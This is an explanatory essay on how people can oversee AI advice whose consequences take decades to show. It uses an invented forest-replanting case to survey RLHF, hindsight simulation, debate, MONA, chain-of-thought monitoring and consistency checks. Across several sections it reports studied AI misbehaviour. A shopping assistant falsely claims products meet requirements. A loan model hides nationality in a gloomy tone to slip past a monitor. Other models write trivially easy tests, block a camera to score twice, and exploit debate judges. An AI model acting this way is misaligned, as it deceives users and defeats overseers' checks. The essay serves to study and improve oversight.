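# Overseeing AI advice whose consequences take decades to show

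## Why is advice with consequences decades away hard to judge?

Someone who asks an AI system for advice can usually tell soon whether it was good, for example by running a program or taking a suggested route. Advice about forests, fisheries and coastlines may take decades to show results, but somebody has to decide now whether to follow it. AI safety researchers study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Ecologists have struggled for much longer with predictions that take decades to test.

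In an invented example, a fire in 2026 burns 500 hectares of spruce on a slope above a town, and the forestry agency asks an AI system what to plant there. The system recommends a mixture of oak and pine instead of spruce, because the valley's summers are getting drier. The agency wants a closed forest that holds the soil in place, and it will take about 40 years to find out whether the slope has one.

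The adviser is the AI system, and the evaluator is whoever must decide how far to trust its recommendation. The evaluator could be a single forester, a panel, or a process in which other AI systems help people check the recommendation. The evaluator must decide before planting season, when there is no forest to inspect.

### Where an AI adviser's idea of good advice comes from

Part of the answer is that people rated its earlier answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model towards answers that people rate highly. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, describe three stages. Developers first take a language model and fine-tune it on good examples of following instructions. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, which gives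 every answer a number *r*. In the common version the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal rewards mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

A rater who compares two replanting plans cannot see how the trees will turn out, and can reward the plan that reads better or the one that agrees with what foresters believe that year. According to Ji and colleagues, the main advantage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that people can judge good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it or write down a reward by hand. That advantage shrinks when the judge cannot see the result. Training also no longer relies on RLHF alone. Lambert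 (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes a newer method that rewards a model for answers in domains where someone can verify them, such as mathematics and code. But nobody can verify a replanting plan this way when the forest will not exist until 2066.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that on hard-to-check work, AI systems seemed to be improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two Claude models that newer ones have since overtaken, and with unusually difficult tasks. Greenblatt expected the more visible faults to fade within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

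Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Many of its methods break a large question into smaller ones. An evaluator who cannot judge a replanting plan as a whole might still judge whether oak tolerates the soil, whether the nursery can supply enough seedlings, and whether the adviser has read the rainfall records correctly. Ji and colleagues attribute the need for such methods to the cost of repeated human evaluation and the complexity of the AI behaviour being evaluated. They do not list delay, and splitting up the question does not remove it. One of the smaller questions will be how dry the valley will be in the 2050s, and the answer to that cannot be checked any sooner than the plan itself.

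### Hard to check at all, and hard to check now

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but people make systematic errors in judging others. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about AI safety research and finds many tasks of this last, hard-to-supervise kind in that field.

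The replanting advice is hard to place in this scheme because its place changes over time. Nobody can say in 2026 whether the slope will carry closed forest in 2066, but a forester with a drone will be able to check in an afternoon when that year comes. The question is already well defined and is only hard to check now. Whether this is the right kind of forest for the valley is a different sort of question, because people who disagree about timber, birds and scenery may still disagree once the trees have grown. Real advice usually contains both sorts of question, and it helps evaluators to separate them, since only the checkable part can build up a track record.

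Developers already train AI on outcomes when the wait is short. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which an AI agent searches for information, states the probability of a future event, and receives its reward only after the outcome is known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses events that have already resolved and hides everything after the moment of prediction from the model, much as in a hindcast. It also gives a good reason to train on outcomes rather than an AI judge's scores. The judge rereads the information the predictor had and can pass on its own biases, whereas an outcome provides evidence that nobody had at the time.

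For the slope above the town, that evidence is 40 years away. Four things make the advice hard to judge: the delay itself, newer models replace the adviser, no one sees how the other option would have turned out, and luck affects the outcome.

### Delay

People correct many of their mistakes by making them and noticing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in a field like psychology, where they are not.

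When results take 40 years, a forester may see the outcome of perhaps one decision in a career. If the agency replants one burnt slope a year and follows the adviser each time, it will have planted 40 slopes before the first one gives a result, and any error in the advice will be in all of them.

Delay also makes it harder to link an effect to its cause, even when the delay is much shorter than decades. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) put AI models in charge of buying for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions of the simulation, a restaurant that received a short delivery would order less weeks later. The models wrote that the falling orders were connected to their own earlier shortfalls in only 69 of 323 such runs. In 12 of those 69, they also protected all their customers against further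 shortfalls within three days of making the connection. The models were running a business rather than judging advice, so the figures don't carry over directly, but the cause was only weeks old and the records could be queried. On the slope, four decades leave time for a beetle outbreak, an increase in deer, or a budget cut that ends the thinning, any of which could explain a failed forest as well as the choice of species does.

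### Replacement of the adviser

The model that recommended a forest will be retired long before the forest has grown. Anthropic's list of retirement dates, *Model deprecations*, shows Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, retiring on 5 August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months from its date. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. If an agency always moved to the recommended successor and models kept lasting about 15 months, it would use about 32 models in 40 years.

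In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In principle, somebody in 2066 could bring back a retired model that gave advice in 2026 and question it, but they would be judging a model that nobody relies on any more.

When the outcome of a model's advice appears decades later, its value as evidence about the models then in use depends on what they have inherited from the earlier one. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so a bad result from the earlier model's advice would be some reason to suspect later models, though a weak one after 30 generations. Human experts retire as well, but a forester with 30 years of practice has at least seen some early plantings grow up, and is the same person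 who made those choices.

### The option not taken

To judge the advice to plant oak and pine instead of spruce, the agency would have to compare how both forests turned out, but it will only see the one it planted. If the oak and pine do well, spruce might have done just as well for less money, and if they fail, spruce might have failed sooner.

*Iterative near-term ecological forecasting* (Dietze, Fox and colleagues, 2018) points out that when managers act on a forecast, they may change the outcome, which makes the forecast wrong and removes the means of validating it. If an AI adviser warns that spruce would die on a slope, and the agency therefore plants none, the warning is never tested. The paper suggests testing the model's code thoroughly, validating its components separately, and constructing careful counterfactuals to show that things now differ from what would have happened without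 the action. These methods are useful, but less direct than planting the spruce and seeing whether it survives.

In a simulation, researchers can replay events with one decision changed, which they can't do on a real hillside. Bansal and colleagues could restart their simulated wholesaler from any morning. They picked out weeks of bad shortages after which a model had written in its notes that more stock was needed but had not ordered it, then replayed the quarter with those orders placed. The business was worth more at the end of the quarter, by an amount equal to between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales, and this difference measures what the missed orders cost.

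### Luck

Good advice can have bad results. An adviser may be right that oak and pine have the better chance of surviving, but a freak summer can still kill the seedlings. So even once the outcome is known, it is weak evidence about the adviser.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether an adviser is good. Suppose that good advisers succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, and that the evaluator starts with even odds that this adviser is good. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. One forest still standing after 40 years would therefore raise the evaluator's confidence that the adviser is good from 50% to 58%, while one failed forest would lower it to 38%.

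To get to odds of 20 to 1, the evaluator has to multiply many such factors together, which is easier with logarithms. If the adviser really is good, each outcome adds on average

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

to the logarithm of the odds. The target is ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and 3.00 / 0.082 is about 36. So the evaluator needs about 36 independent outcomes on average, and an unlucky adviser will need more. A good adviser has roughly a one-in-six chance of managing 22 successes or fewer in 36 attempts, and 22 successes leave the odds at about 1.3 to 1, barely better than where they began.

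The number depends heavily on how far apart good and poor advisers are:

| Success rate, good adviser | Success rate, poor adviser | Outcomes needed on average for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about 8 |
| 70% | 50% | about 36 |
| 60% | 50% | about 150 |
| 55% | 50% | about 600 |

Planting 36 slopes in the same year would shorten the wait for 36 outcomes from 1,440 years to 40, but the outcomes would no longer be independent. One drought can hit all the slopes, and one mistaken belief about oak can spoil every recommendation. The usual approximation is that *n* outcomes that all have a correlation *ρ* with each other carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 36 outcomes carry as much information as 8 independent ones, and adding more slopes could never raise that number above 10.

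Bowkis and colleagues raise the same worry about AI-generated research. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe are weaker evidence than they appear if all ten rest on the same unproven assumption. Because copies of one AI system share weights and training, Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated than those of different human researchers. If so, an evaluator who asks the same model about 36 slopes gets less evidence than 36 independent judgments would provide.

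Luck can mislead even a person who sees the results and compares them honestly. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which one action always yields 1, while another yields 10 in 40% of cases and nothing otherwise. The second action is worth 4 on average, but the first gives the better result in 60% of comparisons, so a model that learns from such comparisons learns to prefer the first.

### Scoring an adviser that states probabilities

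Counting successes and failures ignores how confident the adviser was. If a forest dies, an adviser that gave it a 95% chance of survival was further off than one that gave it 55%. Evaluators can therefore ask advisers for probabilities and score those.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Say the adviser believes that the slope has a 70% chance of carrying closed forest in 2066. If it states 0.7, it will score 0.09 should the forest be there and 0.49 should it not, so the score it can expect is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and states 0.9, it can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Retreating to a cautious 0.5 costs the same, 0.25. In general, for a true probability *p* and a stated probability *q*, the expected score is

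*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets its best average score by stating its true probability.

A score of 0.21 means little until it is compared with a naive baseline, a forecast that needs no expertise, such as "next year will be like this year". If 70% of replanted slopes in the region have ended up as closed forest, anybody who knows that figure can say "0.7" about every slope and also average 0.21. The adviser has to beat that score. Suppose half of the slopes really have a 90% chance of becoming closed forest and the other half a 50% chance. An adviser that forecasts the right chance for each slope will average 0.17, and the gap of 0.04 measures its skill at telling the slopes apart.

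Such baselines can be hard to beat. In the wholesaler simulation, Bansal and colleagues included a fixed buying rule that based orders on recent sales and current prices, and used the same method even when conditions changed. It made an average of $6,412 a quarter. Only 3 of 16 frontier models averaged more, and the best made $7,749. For ecological forecasts, Dietze and colleagues recommend a baseline built from the historical range of variation, much as meteorologists compare a weather forecast with a place's long-term climate.

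### Weather forecasters and ecologists

All these tools need outcomes, which are far more plentiful in some fields than others. A meteorologist who gives one probability of rain a day collects 36 outcomes in just over five weeks, though they are worth somewhat fewer than 36 independent outcomes because wet days come in runs. Ecological forecasting, which predicts changes in ecosystems and the benefits people get from them, has mostly lacked such frequent outcomes. Dietze and colleagues observed in 2018 that most ecological forecasts covered responses to climate over many decades, so researchers could rarely compare them with new data.

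By this account, meteorologists and ecologists responded differently to poor forecasts. The first numerical weather forecasts were unimpressive, but meteorologists issued them anyway, saw how each one had gone wrong, and adjusted their models and measurements. Their skill rose steadily over some 60 years. The prevailing view among ecologists was that biology is too complex to forecast, and that a model should work optimally before anyone applies it. There were exceptions by 2018, such as daily forecasts of algal blooms, weekly forecasts of influenza and annual forecasts of waterfowl numbers. But too few forecasters archived and checked their predictions for anyone to measure whether ecological forecasting as a whole was improving.

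The paper was written by forecasters to argue for more forecasting, and its comparison with weather forecasting needs some care. Weather forecasts also improved because of better satellites and computers, as the paper acknowledges. Most of the error in a weather forecast comes from imperfect knowledge of the atmosphere's present state, so meteorologists know where to spend their money. The paper expresses doubt that any one source of error dominates across ecology. Repeatedly forecasting, observing and updating may well improve ecological forecasts too, but more slowly.

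Ecologists have begun to test more of their predictions against new observations. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (2022) still described such tests as standard in meteorology and rare in ecology. Dietze, White and colleagues (2024), in *Near-term ecological forecasting for climate change action*, argued again that the field cannot focus mainly on projections that reach decades ahead. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (2025) synthesized entries to an open forecasting challenge, on a scale that would have been hard to imagine in 2018. However, it defines "near-term" as up to a decade, and the trees above the town need four decades.

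## What can evaluators learn from the advice itself, before any outcome?

The agency that has to replant the burnt slope has no track record to consult, but it can examine the advice itself. It can ask people to rate the recommendation, have other AI systems debate it, review the reasoning behind it, or check whether the adviser's probabilities contradict each other. Researchers have tried all of these methods, but nearly always on questions whose answers they already knew, so their results don't apply directly to advice about a forest in 2066.

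### Ratings given on the spot

A forester who rates an AI adviser's replanting plan today has to predict how the slope will look in 40 years, and much of that prediction will be based on what the adviser said. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a general fault in RLHF. The value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it, so a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on a prediction. The adviser can influence that prediction, and training on such ratings rewards it for making people too optimistic.

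They make this precise by valuing the same advice in two ways. Let *s* be the state of the world that matters for the decision, such as how much drought an oak can stand on this soil, and let *z* be everything in the person's head when the conversation ends. EU(*s*, *z*) is the benefit the person can expect from then on, added up over time, with later benefits counting for less. Then

foresight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* ~ *b*(*s* | *z*)

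hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* ~ *P*(*s* | *w*)

In the first line, *s* follows *b*, the person's own beliefs after the conversation. In the second, *s* follows *P*, the beliefs of a simulator whose internal state *w* can stay independent of anything the adviser told the person. The person's thoughts *z* remain inside EU in both lines because what people think affects what they do, but those thoughts also affect how good the result looks only in the first line.

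Suppose a closed forest is worth 1 to the agency, a failed one is worth −1, and the plan has a 50% chance of success. An honest adviser leaves the forester believing the chance is 50%, so the foresight value is 0. A more persuasive adviser convinces the forester that it is 90%, which raises the foresight value of the same plan to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the simulator puts the chance at 50%, the hindsight value is 0 in both cases, and the more persuasive adviser gains no advantage.

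### Hindsight simulation

The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose is to show raters a simulated outcome before asking for the rating. Their main test case is an AI shopping assistant, and one round of it goes like this:

1. A shopper who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the assistant about three products.
2. The shopper buys one of them, or nothing.
3. A simulator works out what happens next, for example that the new television does not have 8K resolution after all.
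4. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares two such episodes and picks the better service.
5. Training moves the assistant towards the kind of answer that raters picked, as in ordinary RLHF.

During training, a larger language model acted as the shopper, the simulator and the rater. One small assistant trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true benefit to shoppers was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products met the shopper's requirement when they did not. The same assistant trained with hindsight received a lower average rating, 0.41, but its true benefit was higher, at 0.18.

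Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used an assistant trained by RLHF and 10 used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed before buying something or walking away. They rated the assistant, and then buyers learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. True utility was −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a product with the feature, with higher values for prices closer to that of the cheapest such product.

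| | Trained by RLHF | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who saw only the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good. Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have done better, but the study found no significant link between rating and benefit for the RLHF assistant. An immediate rating may therefore indicate benefit for one adviser but not for another, and evaluators can't tell which is true from the rating alone.

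### A simulator that nobody can check

The simulator in the shop only had to report whether the television had 8K resolution, and it had a table listing every feature of every product. No such table exists for the slope above the town.

The part of the argument about flattery still applies there. As long as the simulator does not read the adviser's sales talk, the adviser cannot improve the simulated forest by describing it well, even if the simulator is inaccurate. Liang and colleagues tested a worse simulator by replacing the larger model with the small assistant's own. True utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

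Errors in the simulator can pass to the adviser. If the simulator gives oak an 80% chance of thriving on this slope when the real chance is 40%, raters will see healthy oaks in four simulations out of five, and training will push the adviser towards recommending oak. The adviser no longer gains by flattering anyone, but it is now confidently wrong about oak. This would be especially hard to notice if the simulator were a copy of the adviser that had learned forestry from the same texts. Simulated outcomes, unlike real ones, can't add information that the simulator lacks.

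One could simulate just the first few years, for which foresters have better data. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what that leaves out. Say that the benefit in any year lies between *r*_min and *r*_max, and that each year counts *γ* times as much as the year before. Then *N* years of accurate hindsight measure the difference in value between two advisers with an error of at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − *γ*).

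Without the factor *γ*^(*N*+1), this is the largest possible difference, so the factor is the share of that difference that may remain unknown. With *γ* = 0.97, a discount of about 3% a year, five years of hindsight leave up to 83% unknown, and 40 years leave up to 29%. These are worst cases, but a forest comes closer to them than a television does, because the buyer of a television sees its resolution on the first evening, while the owner of a young plantation has so far mostly paid for seedlings and fences. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages will need a more elaborate simulation than theirs.

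### Debate between AI systems

If the agency doubts that its foresters can spot the flaws in a persuasive plan, it could have a second AI system argue against the first. In this method, called debate, the two systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Debate helps only if true arguments tend to persuade judges better than false ones do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate helps people judge which of two statements is true. They used 507 people and ten scientific and technical topics that few laypeople know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each. The share of judges who picked the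 true statement rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which is closer to how people normally get advice, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The starting figure is below 50% because the experimenters had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of them, which is encouraging because an evaluator may well hold a false belief about oak. But more than four in ten judges were still wrong at the end. Combining several human judges' answers by weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The opposite happened in mixed panels.

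An agency checking hundreds of recommendations would be tempted to use AI judges, but debate has had mixed results with them. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could more easily explain the drop than the gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

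Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one AI system proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees. They compared this with letting the proposer argue alone, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Adding the critic raised scores by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. As Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, five pairs are too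 few to establish a rule, but both conditions are plausible and an evaluator can test for them beforehand.

Most of the gain came from judges who stopped approving wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, since leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This would help a forestry agency, because a single independent critique takes much less work than a full debate.

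Developers can also train AI systems on debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player solves a problem, a second criticises the solution, the first replies, and a judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI system, rather than a human, rates the outputs. Carro and colleagues describe 2026 work by Kenton and others as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but they also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

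All these experiments used questions with a known answer. On the slope, a critic could point out that the adviser has misread the rainfall records or chosen an oak that dislikes chalk, and a forester could look it up. But if the critic says that the summers of the 2050s will be wetter than the adviser assumes, the forester has nothing to look up. And when both debaters are copies of one model, they share any mistake about oak that the model learned from the forestry literature, so neither can correct the other. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to fields where a program cannot check the answer.

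### Evaluators who do their own research

People naturally respond to doubtful advice by looking things up. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 difficult questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first gave probabilities for two possible answers. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

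After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, whether it was right or wrong. The same was true of a second group, who received $15 for every correct answer. Participants' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, so 20 minutes of research per question made them no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Ten other people worked without any AI answer and also reached 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but the group is too small to conclude much from this.

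Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion after finding support for some claim in its answer. An invented example shows how much this can inflate confidence. Suppose that a fact picked from a sound replanting plan checks out 95% of the time, and one from an unsound plan 90%, because even bad plans mostly contain true facts about trees. Each confirmed fact should then multiply the odds that the plan is sound by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A forester who starts at 75% and confirms five facts should end at about 80%, but one who feels that each confirmation doubles the odds would end at 99%.

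The same work includes a little evidence for hearing both sides. In an earlier experiment, 192 people questioned a language model about four problems each, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, and neither group beat the model alone. But on the problems the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, and it did not recur in the larger study, where participants received suggested research questions instead.

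The order of work is probably the easiest thing for the agency to change. If a forester writes down a preferred mixture of species, and the reasons for it, before reading the adviser's recommendation, the agency has at least one opinion that the adviser did not influence. Recchia and colleagues mention earlier proposals of this kind, such as delaying when people see the AI's answer. They also warn that the bias can arise when evaluators merely guess what the AI would say, so hiding the recommendation may not remove it.

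### Going through the reasoning step by step

Step-by-step review means judging each part of an argument separately instead of judging the conclusion. Developers train models with a version of it called process supervision, which rewards each step of a solution separately. Step-by-step review should suit the replanting advice well, because evaluators can inspect so many of its parts now.

How much a review can achieve before any outcome depends on the claims that can't yet be checked. Suppose a planting plan works only if five claims are true. Four are about soil, seedlings, deer and costs, and can be checked now. The fifth is about the summers of the 2050s. Before the review, the evaluator gives each of the four a 90% chance of being true and the fifth 60%. If the five are independent, the plan's chance of working is 0.9⁴ × 0.6, or about 39%. A review that raises each of the four to 99%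 brings that to 58%. This is a large gain for a few days' work, but further checking of those four claims can't raise the chance above 60%.

Review is also harder than it sounds. In the large study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that broke its answer into points to research. The list did not help, and in the first group of participants, those who had it did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). Experts who looked at the questions thought only about 40% would lead a layperson to useful information. Recchia and colleagues also tried an automated pipeline that split answers into single facts, searched the web for each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draw the conclusion. It did no better than asking a model directly. Current models would surely write better questions than these models from 2023 and 2024, but a reviewer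 who checks many small facts can still miss the one on which the conclusion depends.

### Approval instead of results

Rewarding good steps is not enough if training also rewards later results, because an AI system can learn to take steps that look good but serve another purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with loan applications. A language model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone for some nationalities and then refuse the loan based on that tone, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise.

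Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what the training adds up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards, discounted.

The second term rewards a step for setting up something profitable later, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA drops it and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

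*r*_I(*s*, *a*) + *r*_A(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*_I is the immediate reward, and *r*_A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that an overseer finds promising beforehand. In the loan experiment, the model trained this way made the best decisions possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected them. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the measured reward was lower.

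MONA can in principle train an adviser whose results lie 40 years away, because an overseer approves or rejects each step now and the training does not use results. The training therefore depends heavily on the overseer, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives an idea of how much. Its setting is a small grid where a system should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice.

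| | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. For the third row, Heath replaced perfect approval with a model that learned what to approve from 512 examples. The system no longer cheated, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer runs might narrow the gap. Nobody can judge a replanting plan perfectly, so a realistic overseer would be a person or a learned model.

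Farquhar and colleagues distinguish cheating that takes several steps, which MONA prevents, from cheating within a single step, which it does not. Their example of single-step cheating is an assistant that tells people what they want to hear. A replanting plan delivered in one answer is a single step, so MONA would not stop the adviser from flattering the agency. MONA becomes relevant when the adviser keeps working. Suppose the adviser chooses in 2027 which plots the agency will measure, and earns a reward in 2032 based on how well those plots are doing. Ordinary training would encourage it to choose the plots with the best soil. Under MONA, the reward for that choice depends on the overseer's approval in 2027 and not on the 2032 results.

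Farquhar and colleagues accept that showing simulated outcomes to raters can reduce flattery, but they object to hindsight simulation because they think it invites cheating over several steps. In a variant of the loan experiment, they based approval for the rewritten application on a simulated outcome, which was what happened when a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the loan. The gloomy tone for certain nationalities came back, because that tone steered the frozen copy towards profitable decisions. They therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and recommend other methods against flattery. Liang and colleagues could reply that an adviser can influence what seems good to the overseer.

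Both objections seem right, and which matters more depends on the adviser's job. The case for hindsight is stronger for a single recommendation, where flattery is the main danger, while Farquhar and colleagues have the better case for an adviser that acts on a forest year after year. Either way, somebody has to trust a simulator's or an overseer's view of the 2060s, which nobody can verify. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could strengthen their view by commissioning research or opening a prediction market, though an overseer who delegates must then worry about whether the delegate shares the same aims. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they consider the harm those systems could do limited. They think it may be worth using for much more capable systems, even though it gives up good strategies that people fail to understand along with the bad ones.

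### Reading the adviser's written reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning can contain things that the answer leaves out. For example, if a system recommends oak, its reasoning might mention that the agency's director is known to like oak, or that the system could not find soil data and guessed.

Evaluators should not count on written reasoning remaining this useful for monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, examined two abilities that make it less useful. One is solving problems without writing the reasoning down, which grows as models get better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase. The study treats both as imperfect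 measures, but concludes that together they suggest models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and lists four things that overseers can observe: a model's written reasoning, its internal activity, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The experts disagreed about whether future models will reason in text at all. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports from the institute's tests of new models that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. That paper is about AI agents that do something harmful. A forestry adviser is a much milder case, but its evaluator reads the same kind of written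 reasoning.

A suspicious passage in the reasoning is still very useful because it shows the evaluator where to look, but finding none is less reassuring with each generation of models. Even complete and honest reasoning would only show why the adviser thinks oak will survive, and the adviser may be mistaken.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some mistakes are provable without knowing anything about forests. If the adviser states many probabilities, they have to fit together, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out rules for testing whether they do. Four of them are shown here with invented answers from an adviser that breaks each one:

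| Check | Rule | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 70% that the slope has closed forest in 2066, 40% that it does not |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same chance | 70% for "will survive", 60% for "will not die" |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then A cannot be likelier than B | 35% for a severe fire by 2040, 30% for one by 2050 |
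| And/or | The chances of A and of B add up to the chance of "A or B" plus the chance of "A and B" | Drought 40%, beetles 30%, at least one of them 60%, both 20% |

The third row is the most useful for long-range advice. Any severe fire that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050, so the chance of one by 2050 must be at least as high as the chance by 2040. The adviser's two answers instead imply a −5% chance that the first severe fire comes between 2041 and 2050.

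An evaluator can even show today that these two forecasts will score worse than they need to. Replace both by their average, 32.5%, and add up the Brier scores of the two questions for everything that could happen:

| First severe fire | Score with 35% and 30% | Score with 32.5% twice |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0.9125 | 0.9113 |
| 2041 to 2050 | 0.6125 | 0.5613 |
| Not by 2050 | 0.2125 | 0.2113 |

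The corrected forecasts score lower in every row, and lower is better. The contradiction was therefore a real error, and the evaluator found it without waiting for 2050. The checks are also quick, because an evaluator can ask an AI adviser hundreds of related questions in an afternoon. It makes sense to ask them in separate conversations, so that the adviser cannot look at its earlier answers and make the new numbers consistent with them.

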